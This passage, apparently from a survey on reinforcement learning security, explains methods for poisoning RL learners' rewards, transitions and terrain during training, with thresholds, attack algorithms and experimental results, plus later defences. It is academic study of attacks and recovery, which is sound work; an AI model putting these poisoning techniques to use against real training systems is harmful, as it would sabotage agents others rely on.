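Zhang and colleagues took up that case in 2020. Their learner uses Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. At each step it takes an action, and the attacker adds a shift δ to the reward before the learner updates its table. The attack is white-box with respect to both the learner and the environment. The attacker's decision process has these parts:

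- **State:** (s, a, s′, r, Q), which is the learner's latest transition, the true reward and the whole Q-table.
- **Action:** a shift δ between −Δ and Δ.
- **Transition:** the learner updates its table using r + δ and chooses its next action, and the environment responds.
- **Cost:** 1 if the table fails to favour a target action in any state the attacker cares about, and 0 otherwise.

The attacker tries to minimize the total number of steps the learner spends off target. The size of its shifts doesn't count toward this total, as long as they stay within the limit Δ, so the best attack is the fastest one.

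The running example is a chain of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. The learner starts in position 4, next to the goal, and can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy is always to move right. The target policy differs from it only in position 1, at the far left, where the attacker wants the learner to keep moving left into the wall. The attacker has to change only this one action, but the best policy takes the learner away from position 1.

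### How large the shifts have to be

Adding Δ to every reward raises every return by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). Subtracting Δ lowers every return by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker does, the learner's estimates end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of their true values, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The attacker can therefore move two estimates relative to each other by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ).

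Let g be the largest gap, in any state the attacker cares about, between the value of the best action and that of the best target action. The attack is impossible in the long run if

Δ < Δ₂ = (1 − γ) g / 2.

A similar threshold, Δ₁, is based on the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Below Δ₁, the learner ends up with the truly optimal policy despite the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that a designer can make a learner harder to attack by choosing rewards that leave a wide gap between good and bad actions.

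To show when an attack is possible, they construct one. The attacker picks new values for the learner to arrive at, raising those of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowering those of the alternatives by the same amount. It then works out which rewards would make these values correct. Each reward has to change by Δ/(1 + γ) for the action's own value and by up to γΔ/(1 + γ) for the value of the next state, which together never exceed Δ. The target actions come out ahead if

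Δ > Δ₃ = (1 + γ) g / 2.

The altered rewards stay the same throughout training, so this attack is non-adaptive. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derive the same condition from their convex program for linear environments.

On the chain, with γ = 0.9, moving right from position 1 is worth 0.3851. Bumping into the wall once and then moving right is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3851 = 0.2466. The gap g is 0.1385, which gives Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132. Δ₁ equals Δ₂ because position 1 has the smallest gap between its two actions.

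The theorems don't cover limits between Δ₂ and Δ₃, which differ by a factor of 19. Some of this gap exists because the construction requires a higher limit than necessary. On the chain, a learner that moves left at the wall stays there and can collect a raised reward repeatedly, so a fixed attack that fully exploits this works once the limit reaches about 0.103. In the experiments, attacks with Δ = 0.1 still kept the learner on target for most of 100,000 steps, although a finite run cannot show that the total cost stays finite.

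### Why a fixed attack can be slow

A non-adaptive attack takes effect only after the learner has tried the relevant actions often enough, including those in states it rarely visits. The covering time, L, is the number of steps the learner needs to try every action in every state. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of steps the learner spends off target grows as L⁵. With ε-greedy exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

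In the chain, for example, the learner learns from the altered rewards to move right in positions 2, 3 and 4, as the target policy requires. After that it moves left only by accident, with probability 0.05 per step when ε = 0.1. Getting from position 4 to position 3 takes 20 steps on average. Getting from 3 to 2 takes 400, because the learner usually returns to position 4 first, and getting from 2 to 1 takes 7,620. The whole trip averages about 8,000 steps, and each extra position multiplies the time by about 19.

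In 1,000 simulated runs with Δ = 0.2, the fixed attack left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 steps.

The L⁵ bound is an upper limit, so it does not prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow. The broader evidence comes from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to search for the best non-adaptive attack on chains of 3 to 12 states. Even with a generous limit of Δ = 2, the number of steps off target grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, whereas it grew linearly for adaptive attacks under the same limit.

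### Luring the learner to the wall and back

An adaptive attacker can teach the learner to move left until it reaches the wall, and only then teach it to move right. Zhang and colleagues' *fast adaptive attack* does this by combining a rule for changing rewards with a route for the learner to follow.

The reward rule is greedy. Suppose the attacker currently wants action b in the state the learner is in. If the learner takes b, the attacker raises the reward just enough for b's estimate to exceed all the others by a small margin η after the update. If the learner takes something else, the attacker lowers the reward just enough for that action's estimate to fall below b's by η. The required shift is

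δ = (desired estimate − estimate after an unaltered update) / α.

The attacker must divide by the learning rate α because only that fraction of the shift reaches the table. If the estimate is already where the attacker wants it, the shift is zero. Against a learner that never explores, the rule needs at most A − 1 visits, where A is the number of actions.

Applied directly to the target policy, the rule would fail on the chain. It would teach the learner to move right in position 4, and a learner that never explores would then never see position 1. The attacker therefore works on one target state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the start. It teaches the learner the shortest route to that state, but leaves the target action in place wherever it has already finished. On the chain, this gives four stages:

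1. Teach the learner to move left everywhere. It walks to position 1 and learns to push against the wall.
2. Keep it moving left in positions 4 and 3, and teach it to move right in position 2.
3. Keep it moving left in position 4, and teach it to move right in position 3.
4. Teach it to move right in position 4.

The order matters because if the attacker had finished position 2 first, the learner would turn back there and could reach position 1 only by accident.

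Reversing the learner's preferences this quickly takes large shifts in reward. In the experiments, every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.9. Suppose the learner first moves right, into the goal, for a net reward of 0.9. An unaltered update would raise the estimate for that action to 0.81. To bring the estimate just below 0 instead, the attacker has to subtract slightly more than 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 from the reward. Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that the attack works as designed on the chain from about Δ = 1, which they call Δ₄.

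| What the attacker can do | Limit on each shift (five-position chain) |
|---|---|
| Cannot hold the target policy in the long run | below 0.0069 (Δ₂) |
| Can certainly hold it with fixed altered rewards | above 0.132 (Δ₃) |
| Can impose it quickly with the fast adaptive attack | from about 1 (Δ₄) |

Under adaptive attacks with Δ = 1, the learner spent an average of only 30.4 steps off target. The comparison with 9,430 is not quite fair, because the adaptive attacker's limit was five times as high, but non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly when their limit rose to 1. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones, because knowing the learner's estimates is of little use to an attacker who cannot change them quickly.

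Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of steps off target, which holds when Δ is large enough for every shift the attack calls for:

k|S||A|H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)ᵏ · D.

Here k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and D is the longest expected trip between two states when the learner heads straight for its destination. The first term covers teaching and the second covers travel. The factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ allows for finished target states that block the way, which the learner gets past only by exploring. In grid worlds, the limit is polynomial in |S| as long as k grows no faster than log |S|.

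This guarantee does not explain the result on the chain, where every position except the goal is a target state. With k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ alone is 160,000, compared with about 30 steps in the experiment. The bound holds for any order of target states, so it does not depend on the attacker's choice to start with the farthest.

### Using reinforcement learning to find the attack

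The fast adaptive attack was designed by hand and may not be the best strategy. Since the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, Zhang and colleagues also tried to solve it with reinforcement learning. They used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that are continuous quantities, such as the size of a reward shift.

The original cost gives TD3 little to learn from, because it stays at 1 until the last target state is right. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smoother cost that adds up, over the target states,

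max(0, best estimate for a non-target action − best estimate for a target action + η).

This falls whenever the attacker makes progress in any target state. They trained TD3 for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

Starting from scratch, TD3 never achieved all the target actions in any of four tests, two on chains of 6 and 12 states and two in a 10 × 10 grid with different target policies. Zhang and colleagues suspect that poor exploration was the cause. TD3 explores by adding random noise to its reward shifts, and random shifts rarely lead the learner to a remote state, so the attacker seldom finds out what it would gain there. The learner has the same difficulty on the chain.

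TD3 did much better when it learned adjustments to the fast adaptive attack instead of a strategy of its own. On the five-position chain with Δ = 1, the combination reduced the time off target from 30.4 steps to 13. In the grid, it imposed one target policy in about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-made attack. It gained little on the other target policy because the farthest target state was the start of a path through all the others, which already made the hand-made attack efficient.

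### When the learner is a neural network

A Q-table for the five-position chain has eight entries. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, and its condition includes all the network's weights and its replay buffer, the store of past experience it learns from. An attacker would need all of this in its state to predict exactly how the learner will respond.

Zhang and colleagues tried a reduced version on CartPole, a simple task in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They started with a DQN that could balance the pole for the full 200 steps, and froze all but the last layer of its network to shrink the attacker's state. TD3 then learned to ruin the policy much faster than a simple attacker that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. The experiment shows that the formulation extends to neural networks in principle, but a real attacker could not normally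 freeze most of the victim's network.

Other attacks on deep learners do not need a detailed description of the learner. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. Their attacks corrupted rewards on a small fraction of training steps and caused several standard algorithms to learn poor policies. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which concerns the control of wireless networks, considers an attacker that reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it whenever the learner's recent rewards are high. This very simple rule responds to the learner's progress but involves no planning.

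### Choosing which updates to corrupt

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) attacks policy-gradient learners, which directly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise its return. Such a learner collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy once, and collects a new batch. The attacker intercepts each batch and can alter its states, actions or rewards before the update. It may corrupt at most C of the K updates, and the change to any one batch must stay within a limit that Sun and colleagues call the attack power.

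The attacker never knows the environment's dynamics. In the white-box version it knows the learner's algorithm and parameters. In the black-box version it knows the algorithm but not the parameters, so it trains a copy of the learner on the same data.

Ideally, the attacker would choose corruptions that minimise the learner's return over all the remaining updates, but it cannot, because later batches depend on policies the learner has not yet learned. Choosing the best C of the K updates to corrupt is also a hard combinatorial problem. Sun and colleagues therefore split the task into two simpler decisions: how to corrupt a batch and whether to use the corruption.

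The attacker looks for the corruption that minimises the learner's return after the next update, ignoring later updates. It estimates that return from the current batch, giving more weight to actions that the updated policy would take more often. It also trains its own value network on the uncorrupted experience to make the estimate less noisy. The attacker then improves the corruption by gradient descent, scaling it back whenever it exceeds the limit.

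For a simple policy-gradient learner, a formula gives the effect of each reward on the next policy. For more complicated learners, such as PPO, the attacker changes one reward slightly, simulates the learner's update, and measures the difference. With 80 rewards in a batch, a single gradient step takes 80 simulated updates, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this requires relatively heavy computation.

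The decision about when to attack uses an idea they call the *stability radius*. For a given update, this is the smallest corruption that changes the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount in some state. An update with a small radius is easy to influence. In practice, the attacker fixes the size of the corruption and measures its effect:

1. Simulate the update with the clean batch and with the corrupted one.
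2. Measure how much the two resulting policies differ, on average, in the states of the batch.
3. Compare this difference with those from all the updates so far. If the attacker can still corrupt 30 of the next 100 updates, it goes ahead when the difference is in the top 30%.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on four learning algorithms and five simulated control tasks, including CartPole, a two-legged walker and a running robot, with ten random seeds per result. One baseline corrupted rewards at random. Another used the same corruptions as the full method but chose which updates to corrupt at random. The full method and the second baseline both lowered the learner's reward more than random corruption did, and choosing updates by vulnerability lowered it further in almost every case. Random corruption sometimes helped the learner. The black-box version also worked, though less well than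 the white-box one.

An attacker that could alter states, actions and rewards did better still by picking the most vulnerable of the three at each update. The method could also impose a target policy, which was to always move right in CartPole and in a spacecraft-landing task. An older technique, which altered each state to make the target action look best, mostly failed even with larger changes. It had worked on DQNs, which usually take the action with the highest estimated value. A policy-gradient learner chooses at random according to its policy, so raising the probability of the target action to 0.51 still leaves it choosing something else 49% of the time.

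### What the attacker loses by not planning

Sun and colleagues' attacker saves its budget for vulnerable updates, but it chooses each corruption greedily, ignoring how the next policy will affect the data the learner collects afterwards. An update that changes the policy a lot now may have little effect by the end of training.

*Attacks on Reinforcement Learners as Bi-level Markov Decision Processes* derives a condition that greedy corruptions must satisfy to be optimal over all of training. Roughly, changing a corruption has to affect the return after the next update in the same direction as it affects the returns after later updates, which isn't guaranteed. For a simple policy-gradient learner, the attacker can check the condition once it has seen the later data, but by then it has already chosen the corruption.

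It is unclear how much an attacker loses by not planning ahead in deep reinforcement learning, because the tests did not include an attacker that did. The clustering experiment of 2019 suggests that the loss can be large, but its greedy attacker did badly partly because it was penalized for every change. Sun and colleagues' attacker can use its full power on a chosen update without extra penalty, so it does not have that reason to hold back. The chain is a closer comparison because the size of a change also carried no penalty there, within a limit. In the chain, greedy changes aimed directly at the target policy would never succeed against a learner that does not explore.

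### Learning the environment while attacking it

Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Q-learning require the attacker to know the environment's transition probabilities. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attacker that needs to know neither these probabilities nor the learner's algorithm, but must know which states can follow each state and action.

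The attacker changes what the learner records after each move. It replaces the reward with a false one, r̄(s, a). With probability p(s, a), it also replaces the next state with a random one from those that could have followed. The learner then sees the transition probabilities

(1 − p) × true probabilities + p × equal probabilities for all reachable states.

The attacker can adjust only one parameter for the transitions from each state and action, so it cannot send the learner to a state of its choice. But it can adjust this parameter without knowing the true probabilities, and the false transitions are always ones that could have happened.

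The aim is the same as in the one-shot attacks: to find the smallest alteration under which every target action beats its alternatives by a margin. The attacker keeps a table Q̄ of the values it wants the learner to arrive at. These have to be consistent with the false rewards and transitions:

r̄(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − γ × (expected value of Q̄ at the next state, taking the target action there).

The expectation is difficult to handle because the attacker has only samples. If the attacker penalised the squared difference between the two sides, the penalty's gradient would contain a product of two averages over the next state. Estimating that product without bias takes two independent samples from the same state and action, but the learner's experience provides only one at a time.

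Li and colleagues get around this by treating the false rewards as the solution of a separate inner problem. After each transition, the attacker uses that single sample to move r̄(s, a) a little towards the value estimated from the observed next state. It then uses the current r̄ to adjust Q̄ and p. This is bilevel optimisation, but the inner problem is part of the attacker's own calculation and is unrelated to the learner's decision problem.

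Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Q-learner in a small maze, where a move had a 70% chance of leaving the learner where it was. The learner would normally have moved right from the corner cell, but the attacker wanted it to move down, through cells with a penalty of 5. Over five runs, the learner came to prefer moving down by the intended margin of 1.0. When the attacker was penalized more heavily for changing transitions, it relied more on false rewards, as expected. Li and colleagues do not prove that the method converges.

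The attacker in this method does not use the learner's estimates. Its alterations change during training only because its own knowledge improves, and once they settle, the learner faces a fixed altered environment. The experiment also made learning easier than usual by supplying one transition for each state and action in the maze at every iteration. A learner that had to explore the maze itself might take a very long time to reach the states where the alterations matter, as the learner did on the chain.

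## Changing the terrain at intervals during training

An attacker that changes every reward needs constant access to the learner's feedback. One that can only alter the learner's surroundings, such as the slope of the ground a robot drives over, can still respond to the learner's progress by making one adjustment per attack round.

This approach began as a teaching method. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) compare it to fitting training wheels to a child's bicycle. Demonstrations and promises of sweets do little to help a child ride. Training wheels change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them gradually until the child rides without them.

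### How much of the two-level form existed in 2010

The teacher in this paper wants a learner to follow a policy π\*. It leaves the rewards alone and changes the transition probabilities. The learner improves its policy in iterations, and the teacher can apply a tweak before each one. Let x_t stand for all the information the learner uses to determine its policy at iteration t, u_t for the tweak in force, and F for one step of the learning algorithm. The teacher's problem is then

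min over u₁, …, u_n of Σ Cost(π_t, u_t), where x_t = F(x_{t−1}, u_t) and x_t determines the policy π_t.

This setup already contains most of the upper-level Markov decision process. The state describes the learner, the action changes the learner's environment, the transitions come from the learning algorithm, and the costs add up over time. The definition of the state is stricter than in some later work, because x_t includes anything that affects the learner's next update, such as knowledge carried over from earlier tasks.

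The formulation lacks a strategy that reacts to the learner. Because F is deterministic and the teacher knows both F and the learner's starting point, the teacher can calculate the whole sequence of tweaks in advance, as the attacker could in the two-action example.

The learner in the tests uses policy iteration, a planning method that requires the current transition probabilities, instead of learning by trial and error. At each iteration, it calculates the value of its current policy in every state, treating the current dynamics as permanent, and then shifts towards the actions that look better. Rabinovich and colleagues changed the standard method so that the learner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(τ × the action's value), instead of always picking the best. A small tweak to the dynamics then produces a small change in policy, so the teacher can search for good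 tweaks with gradient-based methods.

The test environment was a *3D grid world*, in which every cell has an elevation. A move downhill usually succeeds but may carry the learner too far. A move uphill usually fails, and the learner may slip sideways. On a 4×4 grid with random elevations, the learner received a reward of 1 for any action that ended in the goal cell and −1 for any other. The learner found the shortest route in four iterations on its own, and in three when the teacher helped by changing the dynamics.

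The teacher then tried to make the learner follow the edge of the grid and avoid the cells in the middle. This also took four iterations, but the teacher's total cost was 7.17, compared with 2.15 for speeding up the shortest route. The final dynamics resembled a terrain with a hole in the middle, which the learner would have trouble leaving. The resemblance is only approximate because the teacher could change the transition probabilities freely, without having to match a physical terrain.

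Rabinovich and colleagues also present a task that they say changes to rewards cannot solve. On a 2×2 grid with the goal in the lower right, the teacher wants a learner in the lower left to go up, then right, then down. If each cell has its own reward, the rewards must rise along this route, or the learner would do better to stay where it is. The goal then has a higher reward than the upper-left cell. A learner in the lower left is next to both, so it goes straight to the goal. The teacher solved the task by tweaking the dynamics instead. But the argument only covers rewards attached to cells. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker can set a separate reward for each action in each cell, so it could also produce the longer route.

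### One attack round

The transferable environment-poisoning attack, or TEPA, turned this teaching method into an attack that responds to the learner. Xu and colleagues point out that teaching and attacking are the same problem mathematically. They fill in the parts of the attacker's decision process as follows:

- **State:** the learner's current policy, represented in the experiments by its Q-table, together with the sum of all tweaks so far.
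- **Action:** a tweak to the parameters that control the dynamics. In the 3D grid world, these are the elevations of the cells.
- **Transition:** whatever the learner's own algorithm does to its policy during a fixed number of steps on the altered terrain.
- **Cost:** a single number that combines the learner's distance from the target policy with the alteration to the terrain.

The attacker's strategy is a neural network with 80 inputs and 16 outputs. On a 4×4 grid, these sizes are consistent with inputs of 64 Q-values (four actions in each of 16 cells) and 16 elevations, and outputs of one elevation change per cell.

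To train the network, the attacker attacks the same learner again and again, each time starting from the original terrain and the learner's initial policy. One attack round has five steps:

1. The network reads the learner's policy and the current terrain, and chooses a tweak.
2. The attacker adds this tweak to the earlier ones.
3. The learner continues from its current policy and trains on the new terrain for a fixed number of steps.
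4. The attacker reads the updated policy and calculates the cost.
5. It stores the old state, the tweak, the new state and the cost, and uses a sample of such records to improve the network.

The rounds continue until the learner takes the target action in every target state or the number of rounds reaches a maximum. The attacker then resets everything and starts again. For the last step, Xu and colleagues use TD3 when the tweaks are continuous and a deep Q-network when the attacker picks them from a fixed list.

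Producing each record therefore takes a whole stretch of the learner's training. Xu reports in a 2023 thesis that training a strategy on a 6×6 grid took 69,537 seconds, or more than 19 hours, while using the finished strategy took about 30 seconds. The attacker can only train its strategy on a copy of the learner that it can reset at will, because the real learner trains once.

### Measuring success and alteration together

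The attacker wants the learner to be close to the target policy and the terrain to be close to the original, but these two aims are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues adopt the 2010 solution, which treats a policy and its terrain as one system. It compares the learner's current policy on the altered terrain with the target policy on the original terrain, which is the attacker's ideal outcome.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

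D(p ‖ q) = Σ over x of p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows as p gives more weight to outcomes that are unlikely under q. Suppose an action used to succeed with probability 0.9 and now succeeds with probability 0.3. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence *rate* extends this to processes that run over time. It is the divergence between the two processes' histories of n steps, divided by n, as n becomes very large. The probability of a history is a product with one factor per step, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step. Over a long history, each state x contributes in proportion to the fraction of time μ(x) that the first process spends there. For processes P and Q, this gives

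rate(P ‖ Q) = Σ over x of μ(x) D(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x)).

To apply this to the attack, treat each pair of a state and an action as one point in the process. Write T_u for the altered transition probabilities, T₀ for the original ones, π for the learner's policy and π\* for the target. The two processes move from one pair to the next with probabilities

P(s′, a′ | s, a) = T_u(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′)

P\*(s′, a′ | s, a) = T₀(s′ | s, a) π\*(a′ | s′).

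The logarithm of their ratio splits into ln(T_u/T₀) + ln(π/π\*), and the cost splits in the same way:

cost = Σ over s, a of μ(s) π(a | s) D(T_u(· | s, a) ‖ T₀(· | s, a)) + Σ over s of μ(s) D(π(· | s) ‖ π\*(· | s)).

The first sum measures the alteration, and the second measures how far the learner is from the target. Both are zero only if the learner follows the target policy on the original terrain in the states it visits. The attacker does not have to choose how to weight the two aims, but it also cannot adjust the weighting.

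In Xu and colleagues' version, the attacker specifies target actions for only some states. In all other states, the target policy is defined to match whatever the learner currently does, so those states add nothing to the second sum.

### A robot at the foot of a slope

Suppose a robot at the foot of a slope can either climb it or walk around it. Climbing reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and walking around with probability 0.8. Whether or not the robot succeeds, its next step takes it back to the foot of the slope, so it spends half its steps there. The attacker wants the robot to walk around, so the attacker steepens the slope until climbing succeeds with probability only 0.3.

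Suppose the robot picks its preferred action 95% of the time and explores the other action 5% of the time, and that the target policy has the same split. While the robot still prefers to climb, the distance between its policy and the target policy adds 0.5 × 0.9 × ln 19 = 1.325 to the cost. The steeper slope adds 0.5 × 0.95 × 1.033 = 0.490.

| Robot's preference | Terrain | Cost from policy | Cost from terrain | Total |
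|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | original | 1.325 | 0 | 1.325 |
| Climb | slope steepened | 1.325 | 0.490 | 1.815 |
| Walk around | slope steepened | 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Walk around | path improved instead | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Walk around | original | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steepening the slope raises the cost until the robot changes its preference, so a greedy attacker would leave the slope unchanged if a round ended before that could happen.

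Once the robot walks around, the steep slope adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost, because the robot rarely climbs it. The attacker could also have changed the robot's preference by improving the path until walking around succeeded 95% of the time. This would change a probability by 15 percentage points, compared with 60 for the slope, but its cost would be higher because the robot uses the path constantly.

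The cost therefore measures how much the learner's experience has changed. Xu and colleagues present it as a measure of the attacker's effort and stealth, but these are different quantities. Steepening a slope that the learner never climbs adds nothing to the cost, yet it may take a lot of work, and anyone who surveyed the site would notice it.

The formula has two further problems, and later work also criticised it. First, the cost is infinite if the learner takes an action that has zero probability under the target policy. Any learner that explores will do this, so in practice the target policy must give every action some probability, as in the example. Second, the fractions μ(s) assume that the process never ends. A learner that stopped at the goal would eventually spend all its time there, so the attacker has to count the return to the start as another transition.

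### Results on two small grids

Xu and colleagues tested TEPA in the 3D grid world. The learner received −1 for every step until it reached the goal, and the attack was meant to make it take a different route from the best one on the natural terrain. The researchers measured the attack's success as the percentage of target states in which the learner took the target action.

They compared TEPA with the two reward attacks that Zhang and colleagues had trained with TD3, one from scratch and the other building on the fast adaptive attack. By the end of the learner's training, TEPA had achieved 95% success, the one that built on the fast adaptive attack 85%, and the one trained from scratch 40%.

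The second environment was a flat grid with two goals, worth 1 and 2. Each step again gave a reward of −1, and the learner's best choice was the less valuable goal. The attacker wanted the learner to go to the more valuable goal and could pick from a fixed list of elevation changes. TEPA achieved 94% success, again more than either reward attack.

These are percentages of states, so they do not show how many learners followed the whole route. A learner can take the target action in most cells along a route and still leave it at the first cell where it takes a different action.

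The comparison is also weak evidence about which kind of attack is stronger, because one attacker changes elevations and the other changes rewards, and there is no common scale for making their alterations equally large. Some of TEPA's alterations were large. In the two-goal grid, it raised by 0.793 the probability that certain moves would leave the learner where it was. The reward attack trained from scratch scored low, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' own finding that TD3 does poorly without the help of a hand-made attack.

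Comparing the attack with a fixed alteration of the terrain would have been more informative. In one successful attack shown in Xu's thesis, the target route ended up sloping downhill from start to goal, the other routes became rugged, and cells across the grid moved up or down by one unit. A learner that started on this final terrain might have found the target route just as quickly. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports such a test, so the experiments show that a sequence of changes works but not that the attacker needed one. The two-action example and the chain show that reacting to the learner can matter a great deal, but in both the attacker changed rewards.

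Both grids were also small, and Xu and colleagues call their environments quite simplistic. According to the thesis, a larger grid would make the attacker's problem harder because there would be more possible tweaks to try and the target states would make up a smaller share of the places the learner might go.

### Training on one learner and attacking another

An attacker can rarely practise on the learner it wants to attack. Xu and colleagues therefore train the strategy on a *proxy learner*, whose algorithm the attacker knows, then use it on one whose algorithm the attacker does not know. In the first version of this test, the attacker could still read the target learner's policy.

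They argue that this should work because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm only affects how quickly the learner finds it. A terrain that makes the target route the best one should therefore work against any competent learner.

The argument holds for learners that finish training and arrive at the same best policy. It applies less well during an attack, because the strategy chooses each tweak based on a half-trained policy, and different algorithms go through different half-trained policies. Learners can also settle on different routes. Sarsa, one of the algorithms tested, is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next, including random ones. It may therefore avoid a steep edge that Q-learning would walk along, because a random move there could bring a large penalty.

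The experiments used three learners: Q-learning, Sarsa and a Monte Carlo learner, which updates its estimates only at the end of an episode, using the rewards it has collected. Xu and colleagues trained one strategy on each learner and used it against all three. Every strategy achieved more than 80% success within 3,000 steps, which met their standard for a successful transfer. The strategy trained on Q-learning did slightly better than the one trained on Sarsa, and much better than the one trained on the Monte Carlo learner.

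They suggest that the difference arises partly because Q-learning explores more than the Monte Carlo learner, so its attacker sees more varied behaviour during training. They conclude that an attacker should choose a proxy that explores a lot. Wu and colleagues repeat this explanation in their 2025 survey.

The experiment gives little support to the explanation based on exploration. All three learners had the same exploration rate (0.1), learning rate (0.1) and discount factor (1), but they differed in how they updated their estimates. A Monte Carlo learner updates only when an episode ends, so in a round of fixed length its policy may hardly change, and the attacker gets less information about what its tweak did. This could explain the result equally well. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would have had to vary the exploration rate of a single algorithm.

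Xu's thesis reports new transfer tests with somewhat different results. All the strategies reached at least 90% success within 500 of the learner's episodes, and each worked fastest against the algorithm it was trained on. The strategies trained on Q-learning and Sarsa were slower against a Monte Carlo learner. The thesis attributes this to how often the learner updates its policy. The thesis's summary nevertheless repeats the earlier conclusion that a proxy should explore more.

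The same difference appears when the attacker trains and attacks with the same algorithm. In the 2021 paper, all three learners reached about 100% within 2,000 steps. In the thesis, Q-learning and Sarsa took up to 4,000 steps and the Monte Carlo learner up to 10,000. The attack works against all of these learners, but its speed depends on how fast each one learns.

### Inferring the policy from behaviour

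In a harder version of the test, the attacker knows neither the learner's algorithm nor its policy, and can only observe its behaviour. Xu and colleagues add two neural networks that infer the policy from this behaviour. An encoder compresses a sequence of the learner's states and actions into five numbers. A decoder uses these numbers to predict which action the learner will take in a given state.

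The attacker trains the two networks together on pairs of recordings from the same round. The encoder reads one recording, and the decoder predicts the actions in the other. Details specific to the first recording do not help predict the second, so the five numbers have to capture the learner's general behavior. The attack strategy takes these numbers as input instead of the policy.

Xu and colleagues trained this strategy on a Q-learning proxy and used it against Sarsa and Monte Carlo learners. The strategy eventually matched the white-box attack but took longer, partly because the attacker had to collect recordings before it could respond.

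Watching behaviour gives the attacker less information than reading a Q-table. A recording shows which action the learner prefers in the cells it visits, but not how close the learner is to switching actions, and it shows nothing about cells the learner avoids. The attacker needed this missing information in the two-action example to choose the smallest sufficient change. A change to the terrain lasts a whole round, so it may not have to be as precise.

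This attack treats only the learner as a black box. In every setting listed in Xu's thesis, the attacker knows the transition probabilities, how a change in elevation affects them, and how much time the learner spends in each state. It needs this information to calculate the divergence rate while training the strategy. The information is easy to obtain for a grid whose rules are written down, but for a real robot on real terrain it may be harder to learn than the robot's algorithm.

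### Whether the behaviour lasts on the original terrain

The attacker ideally wants the learner to follow the target policy on unaltered terrain. The cost function gives it an incentive to work towards this, because any alteration that remains adds to the cost in every later round. But each training run ends as soon as the learner takes all the target actions, so the attacker never practises removing its alterations. Xu and colleagues also measured success while the attack was under way.

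A child who learns to ride with training wheels keeps the new behaviour after they come off because it is also the best behaviour on an ordinary bicycle. If the target policy is worse for the learner on the original terrain, the learner has a reason to abandon it once that terrain is restored. The 2010 experiment with the route around the edge shows the same problem. The average change to each transition probability fell only from 0.058 in the first iteration to 0.036 in the last, and the hole in the middle was still there at the end.

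How long the behaviour lasts depends on whether the robot keeps learning. Suppose it has learned that climbing succeeds 30% of the time and walking around 80%, and the attacker then restores the slope. A robot that no longer explores will walk around forever. With the exploration rate and learning rate from the grid-world experiments, both 0.1, the robot still tries to climb on about one visit in twenty. If each try moved its estimate of climbing's success rate towards the true value of 90%, the estimate would pass 80% on the 18th try. The robot would go back to climbing after about 360 visits to the foot of the slope. The attacker can prevent this only by leaving the slope steep or ensuring that training ends first.

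The second case is realistic, because developers often train a policy in one place and then use it unchanged in another. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) study how a learner can recover after such an attack. They connect several learners to a central server, which builds a shared model of how terrain affects movement. Before a learner starts work on the natural terrain, it collects a little experience there, adjusts the shared model to fit, and improves its policy by practising in the model.

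In the 3D grid world, two episodes on the natural terrain were enough to restore good performance. In Xu's thesis, the grid was 5×5 and the two episodes together contained at most 28 moves. Ten learners shared the server, and recovery worked well even when the attacker had altered the terrain of eight of them. When it had altered all ten, recovery was slightly worse but still effective. A learner that had to build its model without the server failed to recover. The method assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the server.

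The thesis also finds that a learner can recover on its own more easily when the attacker changes the terrain many times than when the attacker changes it once, before training starts. The learner can train its own model to adapt quickly to new terrain, but only if it has experienced several different terrains, and repeated attacks give it that experience.

All of this assumes that the learner suspects nothing during training. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that it continues as normal while its environment changes. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argue that a learner aware of a deterministic attack may be able to reverse it. If the attacker always turns the same true dynamics into the same false ones, the learner can work backwards from what it observed.

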